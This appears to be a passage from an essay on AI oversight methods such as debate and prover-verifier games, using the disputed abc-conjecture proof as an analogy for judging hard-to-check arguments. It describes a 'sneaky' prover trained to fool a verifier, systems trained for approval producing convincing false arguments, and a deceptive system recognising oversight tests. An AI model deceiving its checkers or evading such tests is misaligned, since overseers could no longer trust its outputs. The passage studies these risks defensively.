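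Suppose a conclusion rests on four subclaims, each with a 1 percent chance of being false. If any three are enough, the conclusion fails only when at least two are false, which happens at most 2 percent of the time, so ρ is 2. If the conclusion needs all four, it can fail up to 4 percent of the time, and ρ is 4. The number of debates required for a useful training signal grows like ρ raised to the number of levels of splitting. With ten levels, this is about 1,000 for ρ = 2 and about a million for ρ = 4. A tree that splits each claim into four at each of ten levels also has about a million claims at the bottom, so when every step is necessary, the method saves nothing over checking all of them.

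A mathematical proof is usually an argument of this kind, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention proofs as the obvious case their method may not suit. They suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use probabilities for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Their own paper shows why such checks are useful. An earlier version defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three other researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors. The acknowledgments also thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

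### Training provers to write checkable answers

Researchers can also train the prover to write in a way that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly when it played a "helpful" prover, and for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly when it played a "sneaky" one. They repeated the training over several rounds, so that the verifier learned from increasingly convincing wrong solutions.

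The verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training also produced a better deceiver. Kirchner and colleagues also found that training only for correct answers made the solutions harder for people to evaluate. Their checkable model solved about 60 percent of the problems, against 80 percent for one trained only for correctness, a loss they call the legibility tax. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) that the underlying game has important theoretical limitations.

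In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other translates the solution into a form that a small verifier can check. On a test of 1,024 problems, 57.0 percent of the solver's solutions were right, and 56.9 percent were right after translation. A single prover trained by a method like Kirchner's got 22.3 percent right. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

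A translator could help readers follow IUT, and Hoshi has tried to be one for Project LANA. But Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the original. For IUT, that answer is that the abc conjecture is true, which any translation would preserve and which critics of the proof can also believe. The two sides dispute the reasoning that leads to it. Kenton's judge also had to decide only whether the final answer was right. The accuracy figures from these experiments therefore measure how well judges recognize correct answers, which is easier to test than how well they recognize valid proofs.

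### What eight years without an accepted repair should tell a judge

Scholze and Stix published their objection in 2018, and by 2026 Mochizuki had neither withdrawn the proof nor answered them in a way they accept. How much this should affect a judge's confidence depends on how likely a prover would be to act this way if right and if wrong. The probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose the judge begins by giving the proof a 50 percent chance of being right. If the prover is right but obscure, there is a 25 percent chance each year of an explanation that satisfies the critics. If the prover is wrong but sincere, there is a 10 percent chance each year of noticing the error and withdrawing the proof. The chance of eight years with no accepted explanation is 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, for the right prover. The chance of eight years with no withdrawal is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, for the wrong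 one. The judge's confidence should therefore fall to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.43), or about 19 percent. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Yearly chance of an accepted explanation, if right | Yearly chance of withdrawal, if wrong | Confidence after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 61% |
| 25% | 50% | 96% |

If a prover who is right would have only a 10 percent chance each year of explaining the proof, the eight years give the judge no evidence either way. If the chance is 5 percent, the absence of a withdrawal slightly favors the prover. Supporters who say IUT is too new for most mathematicians to absorb quickly are in effect arguing for low figures like these.

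The last row shows why a judge should not conclude that an author who holds out for eight years is almost certainly right. In the experience of DL, who commented under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, authors who are wrong usually withdraw within months. But authors who are right also tend to answer objections quickly. After eight years, the prover is unusual in either case, and the judge has to ask which kind of unusual behavior is more likely. With 50 percent in both columns, the judge's confidence would stay at 50 percent.

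In the abc case, a 5 percent yearly chance seems too low, because the disputed passage is short and Mochizuki has had strong reasons to explain it. But a judge who gives equal weight to 25 and 5 percent ends up at 47 percent, almost where they began. The lack of a repair is weak evidence if the prover may be very bad at explaining.

A test is more useful if it does not depend on how well the prover explains the proof. Suppose the prover's group gains access to AI systems that write Lean. If the proof is right, the group has a 60 percent chance each year of producing a formal version, and if it is wrong, a 10 percent chance each year of withdrawing it. A judge who gives the proof a 19 percent chance of being right would drop to about 9 percent after one year with neither a formal proof nor a withdrawal, and to 4 percent after two. Even the undecided judge would go from 47 to about 15 percent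 after two such years.

### Rules for a judge

The burden of proof should fall on the prover, because otherwise a sufficiently obscure argument would win by default. The critic has the smaller burden of naming a particular step and saying what would answer the objection. Calling the whole theory suspicious does not meet that burden, and neither does an objection too long for the judge to check.

This rule will sometimes reject a correct proof. Mathematicians assumed that Heegner's solution of the class number one problem had inherited a gap from earlier work by Heinrich Weber. After Heegner's death, Harold Stark found that Heegner could easily have avoided using Weber's result and that the remaining gap was very minor. Mathematicians can usually wait, as Aberdein says of the abc case, but a judge who needs an answer soon may have to act on a claim without accepting its proof and watch for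 signs that the claim is wrong.

A judge should ask for a formal proof when the conclusion has a short formal statement that both sides accept and one bad step would ruin the argument. The abc case meets both conditions. The formal proof should be of the conclusion itself, because a proof of Corollary 3.12 alone could leave the two sides arguing over definitions. The judge should ask for it when the two sides start to disagree about whether a restatement is fair, because further discussion is then likely to widen the dispute.

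Counting supporters is useful only if they might have found different errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader working independently has an 80 percent chance of catching a flaw, and that everyone approves a correct proof. Two such readers would both miss a flaw 4 percent of the time, so if both approve, a judge who was 50 percent confident in the proof should become about 96 percent confident. Suppose instead that all the readers learned the theory from its author, and that there is a 30 percent chance they share a blind spot at the disputed step. However many of them approve, the judge's confidence should not rise above about 77 percent, which is less than the approval of two independent readers would justify.

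Discussion among similar people can make this worse. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the reverse happened. People did best with a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. A judge should therefore ask each verifier for a written verdict before the verifiers confer, and include some who did not learn the theory from the prover.

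Finally, the two sides should write down the disputed claim before they argue about it. A prover who rejects the critic's version should point to the first line that differs and supply a replacement. The two sides should also agree on who will decide and what each would accept as an answer. In the abc case, the claim could be that the q-pilot's log-volume is one of the values the algorithm allows, with the algorithm and the allowed values fully defined. Project LANA has been working toward such a statement. The 2018 Kyoto meeting ended without one, and the two sides' accounts of the meeting differ.

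### How far the comparison with AI holds

The abc dispute is a single case, and it is famous because it has not been resolved, so it can't be used to estimate how often a prover and a critic will reach a deadlock, or how often the prover in a deadlock is wrong. DL's eight to ten cases were resolved in the ordinary way.

Nobody trained Mochizuki to persuade, and his writing has lost him readers. An AI system trained to win a judge's approval is more likely to produce a false argument that seems clear, as in the DeepMind experiment without a critic. Mochizuki's case is more like that of a system trained only to be right, whose solutions became harder to read in Kirchner's experiments. A judge of an AI system should worry both about false arguments that seem clear and about arguments that are hard to read.

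People can also test an AI system in ways that are impossible with a human author. They can run several copies and compare their answers, give it arguments with known errors to see whether it defends them, or retrain it to write for a weaker checker. These tests would help most with a prover that is right but hard to follow. A system that has learned to deceive might recognize some of them.

Mathematics is unusual because Lean can check an argument that nobody understands. In many other fields, a judge can rely on conclusions that do not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies support. If a sixth of all the studies had fatal flaws, at least half would still support it, and nobody would need to know in advance which ones were flawed. The hardest cases, such as a plan for a complex engineering project, have neither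 advantage. The plan may depend on hundreds of steps that all have to work, and may have no formal version. Its judge would be in the position of the number theorists who read Corollary 3.12 before anyone tried to put it into Lean, and might not have years to wait for an explanation.
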